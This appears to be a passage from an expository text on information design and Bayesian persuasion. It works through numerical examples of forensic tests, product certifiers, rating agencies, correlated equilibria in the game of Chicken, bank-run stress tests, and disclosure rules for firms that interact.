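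An informative test has no value to the judge if both posteriors lie on the same arm of the V, because the line joining them then runs along the graph rather than above it. The prosecutor's rule is such a test, since it leaves her posterior at 0 or 0.5, both on the left arm.

A laboratory that wants the judge to be well informed, whatever she does with the information, needs a measure of how wrong her beliefs are. A common one counts guilt as 1 and innocence as 0 and takes the average squared distance between the truth and her belief μ. This average is μ(1 − μ), so the laboratory's value function is −μ(1 − μ), which is convex too, and full disclosure is again best. But aiming for accurate beliefs and aiming for accurate verdicts can lead to different rankings of imperfect tests. The prosecutor's rule cuts the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15 without making the judge's verdicts any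 more accurate, so it is an improvement only for a provider who cares about her beliefs.

### Blackwell's theorem

For anyone who, like the judge, chooses alone from a fixed set of actions, the expected payoff from each action is linear in her belief. She chooses the action with the highest expected payoff at each belief, and the maximum of linear functions is always convex. Free information therefore cannot hurt her on average.

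The statistician David Blackwell used this kind of comparison to rank tests. One test is a *garbling* of another if someone who saw only the other test's result could imitate it by adding random noise, without knowing the state. The less accurate laboratory from the first section matches 70 percent of the guilty and 45 percent of the innocent. The original fibre test matches 70 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent. Someone with only the fibre test's results could imitate the less accurate laboratory by reporting a match for 82.5 percent of the fibre test's matches and about 41 percent of its non-matches.

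Blackwell (1951) proved in *Comparison of Experiments* that test A is at least as useful as test B to every decision-maker, whatever her prior and her stakes, exactly when B is a garbling of A, meaning A's result with noise added. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can add the noise herself and do whatever she would have done with B. It is harder to prove that if no amount of noise turns A into B, some decision-maker would be better off with B. Pruss (2025) states the same ranking in terms of posteriors, so that A is at least as good as B when every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under A.

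Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two states the comparison depends on the two error rates. The fibre test misses 30 percent of the guilty and wrongly matches 10 percent of the innocent. The prosecutor's rule misses none of the guilty but accuses three in seven of the innocent, so neither test is a garbling of the other.

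Which test is better depends on how the judge weighs the two errors. If she minds both equally, the fibre test gives her 840 correct verdicts in 1,000 and the prosecutor's rule only 700. Suppose instead that she assigns a loss of 5 to freeing a guilty defendant and 1 to convicting an innocent one, so that she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one sixth. With the fibre test she frees 90 guilty defendants and convicts 70 innocent ones, for a total loss of 520. Under the prosecutor's rule she convicts 300 innocent defendants, for a loss of 300. A laboratory that wants to help her therefore has to know how she weighs the errors before it can choose between these tests. It can choose without knowing this only when one test is a garbling of the other.

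*Blackwell without Priors* (2025) drops the assumption that the decision-maker starts from a known prior, and ranks one test above another exactly when the second is a linear transformation of the first. This order keeps all of Blackwell's rankings, because every garbling is a linear transformation, and it also ranks some pairs of tests that Blackwell's order cannot compare.

Blackwell's theorem concerns one person deciding alone. When people respond to one another's actions, more information can leave all of them worse off.

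### A test that treats guilty and innocent alike

People might also call a test neutral if it is equally accurate for both kinds of defendant. Suppose a forensic test is correct with probability q whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. After a match, the judge's posterior is

0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q))

The probability of guilt after a match reaches one half when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. If the test is less than 70 percent accurate, it never changes the verdict. The judge acquits even after a match, because she is already right 70 percent of the time by acquitting everyone.

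At 80 percent accuracy, 240 of the 300 guilty defendants and 140 of the 700 innocent ones match. The posterior after a match is about 0.63, so the judge convicts all 380. She convicts 38 percent of defendants and is right 80 percent of the time. Under the prosecutor's rule, she convicts 60 percent and is right 70 percent of the time.

| Test | Posterior after a match | Convictions per 1,000 | Correct verdicts per 1,000 |
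|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 0.39 | 0 | 700 |
| 70% accurate | 0.50 | 420 | 700 |
| 80% accurate | 0.63 | 380 | 800 |
| 90% accurate | 0.79 | 340 | 900 |
| 100% accurate | 1 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Prosecutor's rule | 0.50 | 600 | 700 |

Convictions jump from 0 to 420 at 70 percent accuracy and then fall as the test improves. A prosecutor who had to use a test that is equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants would therefore want the least accurate one that still convinces the judge, while the judge would want the most accurate. Such a test still makes more errors about innocent defendants, because there are more of them. At 80 percent accuracy, the judge convicts 140 innocent people and frees 60 guilty ones.

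### A certifier who needs volunteers

Unlike the forensic laboratory, which tests every defendant, a product certifier usually tests only the sellers who apply, so its disclosure rule affects who applies as well as what buyers learn. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study a certifier that measures quality perfectly and aims only to minimise the average squared error in buyers' estimates of it. They find that the certifier should not publish the exact quality it measures.

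In the main example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, here 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of her product, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Applying costs the seller 40 in time and paperwork (an invented number), whatever her product's quality.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers with quality 80 or more apply. A seller at 80 gets 80 − 40 = 40 by applying, the same as by selling uncertified, because uncertified products range from 0 to 80 and sell for their average of 40. A seller at 70 would get only 30 by applying. Buyers learn the exact quality of the top fifth of products, but only that the rest are below 80.

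Suppose the certifier reveals only whether quality is above 50. Certified products now sell for 75 and uncertified ones for 25. The difference of 50 more than covers the cost, so every seller with quality above 50 applies. A seller with quality 55 applies because buyers can't tell her certified product from much better ones.

An "honors" scheme does better still. The certifier publishes exact scores of 80 and above and gives a plain pass to scores from 40 to 80. Products with a pass sell for 60 and uncertified ones for 20, so the difference just covers the cost of 40.

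| Scheme | Share of sellers who apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | 833 |
| Exact scores | 20% | 427 |
| Pass-fail at 50 | 50% | 208 |
| Pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | 60% | 107 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact scoring is never the most informative scheme when applying is costly, and that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honors. As the cost falls toward zero, the best scheme gives exact scores to nearly everyone. Exact scoring can also attract no applicants at all. If quality runs from 0 to 100 and the number of products at each level is proportional to quality, even the best seller gains only about 33 over the average, so nobody applies when the cost is higher than that. A pass-fail scheme with a very low bar still attracts applicants at costs up to about 67, because buyers then assume that a product without the certificate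 is nearly worthless.

Like the prosecutor, this certifier must be able to commit to its disclosure policy. Once sellers have applied, it could inform the public better by publishing the scores it promised to withhold, but if sellers expected this, those of middling quality would not apply.

The explanation fits the labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen collected. Of 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries, only five give exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels do. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and voluntary and mandatory schemes may differ in other ways. When the Federal Trade Commission tested EnergyGuide, it found that consumers learned most from exact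 costs, which counts against the rival explanation that consumers cannot cope with detail.

### A certifier who lives on fees

An inspection firm's payoff depends on how many sellers pay it, not on what buyers do, so its value function is flat only once it has its customers. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's "maven", an outsider with information that the players of a game want, is another such party. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies a monopolist of this kind and finds that, in a class of markets, it reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard, yet can take a large share of the surplus.

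For example, in the same market, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each seller knows her own, but now the only cost of applying is the certifier's fee. The certifier sells a certificate for 50 to anyone whose product is better than the very worst, and all those sellers buy it. Certified products sell for their average of 50, while a product without a certificate sells for 0, because buyers conclude that it is the worst. After paying the fee, the sellers are left with nothing, and buyers know no more about certified products than they did before. Without the certifier, every seller would have received 50.

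The certifier would earn much less by disclosing exact scores. With a fee of 25, only sellers above 50 would apply, since a seller at 50 gets 25 with or without the certificate. Half the sellers would pay, for an average of 12.5 per seller, and no other flat fee does better. The uninformative certificate earns more because nearly every seller needs it to keep buyers from inferring low quality.

Celik and Strausz (2026) point out in *Informative Certification* that the worst seller does go without a certificate, so buyers who draw this inference about an uncertified product are right. The inference therefore does not rely on a strange belief about an unexpected event.

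The inference requires sellers to know something about their product's quality. If a seller knows nothing about it and buyers can see whether she had the product tested, refusing a test reveals nothing, and she can keep the whole 50. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows that an intermediary can still profit if sellers can hide both the result and the fact that they took the test.

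Suppose a product is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and an intermediary sells a perfect test. At a fee of 50, there is an equilibrium in which every seller takes the test, buyers assume a product with no disclosed result is worth 0, and the intermediary collects all the expected revenue. There is another in which nobody takes the test and every product sells for 50. At a fee just below 25, every seller takes the test in every equilibrium. If buyers expected no tests, a seller who took one could show a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and get 50. She would get 75 on average, a gain of 25, which exceeds the fee. Because she cannot credibly promise not to take the test, she pays the fee and ends up with about 25 on average instead of 50.

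Haghpanah and colleagues find that the intermediary can guarantee itself the most revenue by using a noisy test and charging to disclose the score. The information has no social value in their model, and sellers would be better off if nobody sold it. They conclude that a large and profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certification helps anyone.

### Why some fee-seekers reveal more

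Lizzeri's certificate is uninformative partly because the certifier charges a flat fee. If the fee could depend on the quality it finds, the certifier could publish the exact figure and charge a seller whose product has quality 70 a fee of 70. It would still collect 50 on average. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove this more generally. The certifier can make the same profit, and the same trades take place, whether fees are flat or depend on the quality found. With a flat fee, however, it usually has to group good and bad products together so that all sellers are willing to pay.

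After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators worried that rating agencies earned more from favourable ratings, and proposed flat fees paid in advance. A flat fee makes an agency indifferent to the result, which is one meaning of neutrality, but in Pollrich and Strausz's model it also leads the agency to publish coarser ratings. The model assumes that the agency follows its announced rule, so it leaves out the inflated ratings that worried the regulators.

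Celik and Strausz show that a certifier who charges a flat fee for each certificate can still reveal a great deal by offering several certificates. In their model, the seller has only partial knowledge of her product's quality, and buyers want more units of a better product, so information helps them buy the right amount. The certifier offers uninformative certificates at different prices. More confident sellers buy more expensive certificates, and buyers infer a seller's confidence from the price she paid. Each seller earns no profit whichever certificate she chooses, so she is indifferent between them and willing to choose honestly.

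In Celik and Strausz's worked example, full information about quality would create a surplus of 1/2. The certifier earns 1/4 by selling an uninformative certificate at a single price and 1/3 by selling it at a range of prices. A real test could raise the surplus further, but the certifier doesn't offer one. If it gave less confident sellers a better test, confident sellers would be more tempted to choose that option, since they are more likely to pass, and the certifier would have to lower confident sellers' fees to keep them from switching. Celik and Strausz prove that the most profitable menu always reveals everything the sellers know and limits what a test could add, but providing no new information at all is specific to this example.

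Other changes to Lizzeri's assumptions lead to more disclosure. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, finds that a monopolist may want to reveal information when buyers have their own noisy estimates of quality. Weksler cites two other examples. In work by Peyrache and Quesada, the intermediary reveals part of what it knows because buyers dislike risk or sellers compete. In work by Faure-Grimaud and co-authors, it reveals everything to the market because sellers are only partly informed and can renegotiate their contracts.

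### Three neutral aims in one market

Information providers' aims can differ even within a single market. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, compare a certifier that wants profit with a regulator that wants buyers to be well informed. Nobody knows a product's quality at the start. A seller can buy a test and then show or hide the result, and if she hides it, buyers cannot tell whether she had the product tested. Better products are worth more to their owners, so a seller will keep hers if she expects too low a price.

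Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller values her product at 80 percent of its worth to buyers. Each test costs the certifier a small amount. Without tests, products would sell for 50 and a seller would expect to get 40 from keeping hers, so every seller would sell, for an average gain of 10.

The profit-seeking certifier sells an exact test for 18, and five ninths of sellers buy it. Those with results below 40 hide them, and products without a published result sell for 40. An untested seller is just willing to sell at that price, and a tested one expects 58 before paying the fee. Collecting 18 from five ninths of sellers gives the certifier an average of 10 per seller, which is the whole gain from trade. If it tested everyone, buyers would treat a missing result as proof of the worst quality, so an untested seller would keep her product and the highest possible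 fee would drop to 10. The certifier would collect the same amount but pay for more tests.

The regulator chooses a less precise test and lets the certifier set the fee. The test gives exact scores above 80 and a single grade below. Products with that grade are worth 40 on average, so an untested seller is willing to sell even if buyers assume the worst about her. The certifier's best fee is 10, and every seller pays it. Only a fifth of products have an exact score, compared with a third under the profit-seeker's test, but the average squared error in buyers' estimates falls from 533 to 427.

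A provider that cared only about the total gains of buyers, sellers and the certifier would want no tests, because every product changes hands with or without them and each test costs money. Asseyer and Weksler call this stark conflict an artefact of their simple model. If information helped a seller decide how much to invest in quality, or a buyer decide how to use the product, a provider that cared about welfare would want to provide more of it.

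They suggest their result may explain why the Energy Star label has three possible grades and covers 96 percent of the American dishwasher market, while credit ratings have around 20 steps and cover only about half of American municipal bonds. The pattern fits their result, although dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways.

### What competition does

Lizzeri found that competition among intermediaries can lead to full revelation. Suppose his monopolist sells its uninformative certificate for 50 and a rival offers exact scores for 10. A seller whose product is worth 90 now keeps 80 instead of nothing, and every seller above 10 gains by switching.

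The same kind of rival does harm when the existing certifier already wants to inform the public. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's pass-fail scheme with a cost of 40, passing products sell for 75, so a rival that offers exact scores attracts every seller above 75. The average quality of the remaining pass group then drops, and more sellers leave until a pass is not worth the cost. Only sellers above 80 then apply anywhere, as they would with exact scores alone, and the average squared error rises from 208 to 427. Harbaugh and Rasmusen remark that a certifier who cares about consumers' information would not compete in this way, but a profit-seeking rival has no such reason to hold back.

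Competing certifiers may also help sellers to conceal failures. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, use academic journals as their main example. Most journals do not publish lists of rejected papers, so authors can start with a demanding journal and then try lesser ones. Readers then suspect that a paper in a lesser journal has been rejected elsewhere, which gives authors more reason to submit to demanding journals first. Farhi and colleagues find that forcing certifiers to reveal rejections helps sellers as a group but leaves buyers less informed about quality.

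In *Mediation Markets*, Corrao (2023) studies rating agencies that cannot check the facts and rely on what the issuer of a security reports. He compares the contract that is best for a monopolist agency with the one that is best for the issuer, which represents competition among agencies. The monopolist must leave issuers some profit so that they report truthfully, and trying to keep that profit small often leads it to reveal more than issuers would like.

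### Bribes

A bribe can give an otherwise neutral certifier a stake in a producer's success. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, ask when a certifier will refuse such a bribe. In their model, the certifier stays in business indefinitely and meets a new producer in each period. The producer chooses how much to invest, which determines the probability that the product is good. Buyers learn the quality by using the product, and they never trust the certifier again if its certificate was false.

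Suppose a good product is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and a producer who wants a probability e of making a good one must spend 50e². If the certifier reveals quality exactly, its most profitable fee is 50. Only producers with good products pay it, so a producer gains 50 from making a good product and invests enough to succeed half the time. The certifier earns 25 per period on average.

A producer with a bad product would pay almost 100 for a false certificate. The certifier will refuse only if its future profits are worth at least 100, or four times what it earns in a period. Pollrich and Wagner express this through the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Honesty requires

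δ ≥ v / (v + π)

where v is the value of a good product and π is the certifier's profit per period. Here the threshold is 100/125 = 0.8.

The certifier can lower its fee by giving vaguer certificates. Suppose it gives gold certificates to a random two thirds of good products and silver ones to all other products, including the bad ones. A quarter of silver products are good, so silver products sell for 25. The certifier charges every producer 25, and all are willing to pay. Gold products sell for 75 more than silver ones, and two thirds of good products get gold, so a good product still earns its producer 50 more on average than a bad one. Investment therefore stays the same, as does the certifier's profit of 25.

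Bribery is now less attractive, though. A bad product already gets a silver certificate worth 25, so a false gold one adds only 75. The certifier can now refuse if its future profits are worth three times what it earns in a period, and the threshold for δ falls to 0.75. Producers with good products might also pay to be sure of gold, but in this example that temptation is weaker. Pollrich and Wagner prove that a rule of this kind always allows honest certification at some discount factors where full disclosure does not. They warn that banning vague certificates could destroy the market if certifiers earn too little to resist bribes.

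An uninformative certificate like Lizzeri's would remove the motive for bribery, since nobody pays extra for what every applicant gets. But every certified product would then sell for the same price, and no producer would spend anything on quality. Even an informative certifier weakens the incentive to invest in quality, because its fee takes part of the reward. In the example, producers succeed half the time, but if buyers could see quality, producers would invest until success was certain. Albano and Lizzeri similarly conclude in *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) that a certifier raises quality above what it would be without one, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

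## Which outcomes a disclosure rule can produce in a game

In the certification models, a buyer only has to work out what a product is worth. Often, though, a person's best choice also depends on what others will do, as it did for the two judges who wanted their verdicts to agree. A provider of information can then influence people's choices by changing what they expect one another to do, even with signals unrelated to the state.

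### A device that only draws lots

A woman and a man drive toward a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or drive on. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

| | He yields | He drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| She drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Both drivers know all the payoffs, so nothing about the game is uncertain. Without signals, it has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver drives on and the other yields. In the third, each drives on with probability 1/3. A driver then expects 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 from yielding and 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 from driving on, so she has no reason to favour either.

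A traffic light is in effect a public signal, since each driver can infer the other's colour from her own. If it is equally likely to turn green for either driver, each has an expected payoff of 4.5. A public signal doesn't change the payoffs, and each driver knows what the other has seen, so after every signal they must play one of the three equilibria. Their payoffs add up to 9 in each of the two lopsided equilibria and to 28/3 in the one where they randomize. A public signal that treats the drivers alike therefore gives each of them at most 14/3, or about 4.67, slightly more than with the traffic light.

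Aumann showed in 1974 that private signals can do better. Suppose a device draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only she drives on, or only he drives on. It tells each driver only his or her own part. Would she follow her recommendation if she expected him to follow his?

- If she hears "drive on", he must have heard "yield". She gets 7 by driving on and 6 by yielding, so she drives on.
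- If she hears "yield", he is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "drive on". She expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from driving on, so she yields.

The same checks work for him, and each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. *Obedience* requires that each player want to follow the recommendation, given what it reveals. A way of drawing recommendations that satisfies obedience is a *correlated equilibrium*.

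The device has to tell each driver only their own recommendation. If it announced to both that it had drawn "both yield", each would drive on to get 7 instead of 6. A driver who is privately told to yield does so only because the other may have been told to drive on.

The device can draw "both yield" with probability up to 1/2. At that limit, with probability 1/4 on each lopsided outcome, a driver told to yield is indifferent between obeying and driving on, and each driver expects 5.25. Drivers may also be willing to obey a device that leaves both of them worse off than the random equilibrium, which gives each of them 14/3 without any device. If the device draws "both drive on" with probability 1/5 and each lopsided outcome with probability 2/5, a driver told to drive on expects 14/3 from either action, and a driver told to yield strictly prefers to yield. Each driver then gets only 3.6 on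 average.

### Obedience when the signals depend on the state

A provider who can also make the signals depend on the state can do more. Let p(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and let σ(a | ω) be the probability that the rule recommends the combination of actions a in that state. Suppose the rule sometimes recommends action aᵢ to player i. Obedience requires that for every other action bᵢ she could take instead,

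Σ p(ω) × σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over all states ω and all combinations a₋ᵢ that the rule might recommend to the other players. The product of the first two factors is the probability of that state together with those recommendations. The bracket is her gain from following the recommendation instead of switching, where uᵢ is her payoff. Bayes' rule would divide every term by the total probability that she hears aᵢ, but this doesn't change the sign of the sum.

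The inequality reduces to the checks for the two drivers when there is one state, and to the condition for persuading the judge when there is one player. For the prosecutor's signal "guilty", the sum is 0.3 × 1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 × (−1) = 0, so the judge is just willing to convict.

Bergemann and Morris call a rule that satisfies the inequality for every player a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. Together, these rules produce every outcome that any disclosure rule can produce. To see why, suppose a provider sends signals of any kind, such as test results or rumours, and the players settle into a Bayesian equilibrium. The provider could instead recommend to each player the action she takes after her signal. As with a single receiver, she will still want to take that action, given that the other players act as before. The new rule is therefore obedient and leads to the same outcome. Conversely,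 an obedient rule is itself a disclosure rule whose signals are recommendations, and following them is an equilibrium.

The obedience inequalities are linear in the rule's probabilities, so a provider can find its best rule by linear programming, even when there are too many states to draw the value function. If the players have private information, the inequalities must hold for each type of each player.

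### One set of outcomes and many aims

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) illustrates the method with a bank that is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. A depositor can keep his money in the bank ("stay") or withdraw it ("run"). Running gives him 0. Staying gives him −1 if the bank is insolvent and some amount between 0 and 1, say 0.9, if it is solvent. Without more information, he expects 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05 from staying, so he runs.

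Let S be the probability that he runs when the bank is solvent and I the probability that he runs when it is insolvent. He obeys a recommendation to stay if

0.5 × (1 − S) × 0.9 − 0.5 × (1 − I) ≥ 0

which rearranges to I ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 × S. Whenever this holds, he also obeys a recommendation to run. On a graph with S on the horizontal axis and I on the vertical axis, the pairs that satisfy the inequality form a triangle, and each corner is the favourite of a different provider.

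| Provider's aim | Runs on a solvent bank | Runs on an insolvent bank | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As few runs as possible | 0 | 10% | Pass every solvent bank and 90% of insolvent ones |
| The right decision for the depositor | 0 | 100% | Reveal everything |
| As many runs as possible | 100% | 100% | Reveal nothing |

A regulator who designs stress tests to prevent runs has the first aim. Its test passes 500 solvent and 450 insolvent banks out of 1,000. The depositor's average payoff from staying with a bank that passed is (500 × 0.9 − 450)/950 = 0, so he is just willing to stay. A speculator who has bet against the bank would have the last aim.

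The inequality that defines the triangle contains only the depositor's payoffs and the prior. The provider's payoff does not appear in it or in the general obedience inequality, so the provider's preferences affect which outcome it picks but not which outcomes it can reach. Bergemann and Morris therefore solve such problems in two steps, first finding all the Bayes correlated equilibria and then looking for the one the provider likes best.

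If a provider's payoff depends on the state and on what the depositor does, its expected payoff is linear in S and I, so it always reaches its highest value at a corner of the triangle. Suppose a laboratory uses a test that is right 80 percent of the time in either state. The depositor stays after a good result and runs after a bad one, so S is 0.2 and I is 0.8, which is a point inside the triangle. Such a point can be a best choice only for a provider that is indifferent among all the points because it does not care what the depositor does. A provider that does care would end up there only if it could not choose its rule freely.

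The set does not depend on the provider's aims, so it is useful even when no one designs the signals. Bergemann and Morris recommend it to analysts who do not know what the players have heard. Suppose records show runs on 40 percent of solvent banks and 30 percent of insolvent ones. The inequality requires runs on at least 46 percent of insolvent banks. No information from any source could have led a depositor with these payoffs to act this way, so the analyst must have the payoffs or the prior wrong. *Static Information Design* (2016) describes the same approach to a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays his bid. Without assuming anything about what the bidders know, the analyst can calculate a low but positive lower bound on the seller's expected revenue.

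What the depositor already knows limits how far the regulator can prevent runs. Suppose he hears a rumour that is right 70 percent of the time, and the regulator knows which rumour he has heard. After a good rumour he stays, so the regulator discloses nothing. After a bad one the probability that the bank is solvent is only 0.3, and the regulator can persuade him to stay with at most 39 percent of the insolvent banks. The lowest achievable rate of runs on insolvent banks therefore rises from 10 percent without a rumour to 43 percent. It is 67 percent if the rumour is right 82.5 percent of the time, and 100 percent if it is always right. A rumour that is right less than about 53 percent of the time doesn't change the lowest achievable rate, because without disclosure he would run after either rumour.

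The set is smaller still if the regulator does not know which rumour the depositor has heard and must ask him. Bergemann and Morris prove that giving a single player better information, in Blackwell's sense, shrinks the set of reachable outcomes in every decision problem, and that any change in information that does this must be an improvement in Blackwell's sense. They extend this result to games using a version of Blackwell's order called individual sufficiency.

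### Telling both firms together or each one alone

With two or more players, the provider must also decide who learns what. Bergemann and Morris study a government that wants as many firms as possible to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. In a two-firm example with invented payoffs, investing yields 0.4 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and staying out yields 0. If both firms invest, each also gets an extra payoff, which is positive if their projects help each other and negative if they compete for the same customers. Without information, neither firm invests.

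| Extra payoff if both invest | Good state | Bad state | Expected number of firms investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Both invest | Both invest 56% of the time, otherwise neither | 1.56 |
| −0.1 | Both invest | One invests 60% of the time, otherwise neither | 1.30 |

When the firms want to match, a firm told to invest earns 0.5 in the good state and loses 0.9 in the bad one, provided the other firm also invests. It will follow the recommendation if the government recommends investing in at most 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, of bad states. If the government sometimes told only one firm to invest in the bad state, that firm would lose 1 instead of 0.9, and the government couldn't recommend investing to it as often, so the best rule is a public signal.

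When the firms prefer not to match each other's choices, a firm earns only 0.3 in the good state. In the bad state it loses 1 if it invests alone and 1.1 if the other firm also invests, so the government does best to encourage at most one firm in that state. Each firm can then hear "invest" in 30 percent of bad states, compared with 27 percent if both always heard the same signal. The signals have to be private, because a firm that knew it was the only one to hear "invest" would know that the state was bad. The government does not care whether the firms act alike, so it prefers public or private signals only because they make obedience easier.

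A provider with a different aim would choose a different point in the same set. Suppose that investing pays 0.6 in the good state and that the government wants at least one firm to invest. It can ensure this by telling both firms to invest in the good state and one firm, chosen at random, to invest in the bad state. A firm told to invest thinks the state is good with probability 2/3 and expects 2/3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 1, or about 0.07, before counting any extra payoff. With an extra payoff of −0.1, it is just willing to invest.

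Even a government that cares only about the firms' joint profits may hide information. Suppose each firm also gains whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. This gain doesn't change either firm's best choice, so the set of reachable outcomes stays the same. In the example where the firms want to match, if the gain is above 0.9, both firms are better off when both invest in the bad state. A benevolent government would then choose the same rule as one that wanted as much investment as possible. With a single firm and no such gain, it would reveal everything.

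Competing producers who are unsure of demand each want accurate information, but each also wants to produce more when its rivals produce less. These aims conflict because firms that learn the same thing tend to change their output together. Bergemann and Morris find that sharing all information is best for the producers if their output has little effect on the price, and sharing none is best if the effect is large. In between, it is best to give each firm its own noisy estimate of demand.

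The best disclosure rule may treat identical players differently. In *Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents*, Eliaz and Forges (2012) consider two firms with no production costs that each choose how much to produce, and an information provider who cares about their joint profit. The price is demand minus total output. Suppose demand is 8 or 16 with equal probability.

| Who learns the level of demand | Total output, low demand | Total output, high demand | Average joint profit |
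|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Both firms | 5.33 | 10.67 | 35.56 |
| One firm | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| A single owner of both firms | 4 | 8 | 40 |

Eliaz and Forges prove that a provider who can commit to a disclosure rule maximizes two firms' joint profit by telling one firm everything and the other nothing. Each firm ignores how its output reduces the other's profit, so together they produce more than a single owner would. Whatever the provider reveals, this excess averages at least a sixth of average demand, or 2 in this example. The loss in joint profit is the square of the excess, so the average loss is smallest when the excess is exactly 2 at both levels of demand. Informing only one firm achieves this.

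The informed firm earns 20 on average and would earn only 17.8 if the other firm also knew, so it has no reason to pass the information on. The uninformed firm earns 16, as it would if neither knew. Eliaz and Forges also give conditions under which a provider who already knows the state can reach the same outcome without commitment. In general, though, such a provider cannot reach the whole set of outcomes.

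### When the players may settle on another equilibrium

The result that a provider can achieve any Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes that the provider keeps to its disclosure rule and that the rule can depend on the state, even if the provider never learns it. Bergemann and Morris also assume that there is one provider, that every disclosure rule is available at no cost, and that the players act only once. Little else is necessary with a single receiver, but with several, the players must also settle on the equilibrium the provider intends.

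This can fail for the drivers because if each expects the other to ignore the device, each does best to ignore it too. All three original equilibria therefore survive. A device whose signals are unrelated to payoffs can add equilibria but never remove one. *Coordination via correlation*, a study of how people learn to use such devices, points out that the extra equilibria make the players' coordination problem worse.

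Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, took a more cautious view of what an outsider can achieve, counting only the outcomes that he can make the unique Nash equilibrium by passing on information. They call the outsider a maven and these outcomes his *inducible set*. In Chicken, a maven who could only draw lots would have an empty inducible set. They use the set to measure how far a maven can manipulate a game and what his information is worth, and they characterise it for two-player zero-sum games.

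Thirty years later, economists returned to the problem as *adversarial equilibrium selection*, in which the provider assumes the players will settle on the equilibrium it likes least. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva's *On Information Design in Games* (2020) extended concavification to games by working with players' beliefs about one another's beliefs, and found the best rule for an investment game under this assumption. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi's *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (2024) solved the problem for a large class of two-action games in which each player gains more from the high action, such as investing, when others choose it too.

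Their main example has two firms and a state that is good or bad with equal probability. Firm 1 pays 7 to invest and firm 2 pays 8. A firm that invests earns 3 if the other firm also invests, plus 9 if the state is good. Both firms therefore invest in the good state whatever the other does, and neither invests in the bad state. The provider wants as many firms as possible to invest.

If the provider can choose the equilibrium, it always tells firm 1 to invest, and it tells firm 2 to invest in every good state and in 80 percent of bad ones. When firm 2 hears "invest", the state is good with probability 5/9, so its expected payoff from investing is 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 and it follows the recommendation. Firm 1's expected payoff is 0.2. On average, 1.9 firms invest. But if each firm expects the other to stay out, the expected payoff from investing is −2.5 for firm 1 and −3 for firm 2, so both staying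 out is also an equilibrium.

| Disclosure rule | If the provider can choose the equilibrium | In the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule with public signals | 1.8 | 1.29 |
| Best rule with private signals | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With public signals, the provider can guarantee investment only if firm 1 would invest alone, which requires a probability of 7/9 that the state is good. Private signals let it encourage investment whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad, so the state is good with probability 2/3 when it encourages investment. If both firms simply heard "invest", firm 1 would expect −1 from investing alone and 2 from investing together, while firm 2 would expect −2 and 1 respectively. Neither would gain by investing alone, so both staying out would still be an equilibrium, and the provider needs subtler private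 signals to rule it out.

In the solution Morris and colleagues describe, each firm gets a number instead. The provider draws a starting number and puts the two firms in a random order, with firm 1 first two-thirds of the time. The first firm in the order gets the starting number, and the other gets the next number up. The starting number varies so widely that a firm can infer almost nothing about its place in the order from its number, unless that number is 1. Occasionally, when the state is good, both firms get a 1. The provider makes this much more likely than any other way of getting a 1, so a firm with a 1 is nearly certain that the state is good and invests whatever the other firm does.

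If a firm with the number 2 comes second in the order, the other firm has a 1 and will invest. Suppose the firm with the 2 expects the other firm to invest only in that case. Firm 1 comes second with probability 1/3, so its expected payoff from investing is −1 + 3 × 1/3 = 0. Firm 2 comes second with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff is −2 + 3 × 2/3 = 0. If the provider encourages investment in very slightly fewer bad states, both expected payoffs become positive, and a firm with a 2 invests. The same reasoning then applies to a firm with a 3 and to every higher number, so every firm that gets a number invests in every equilibrium.

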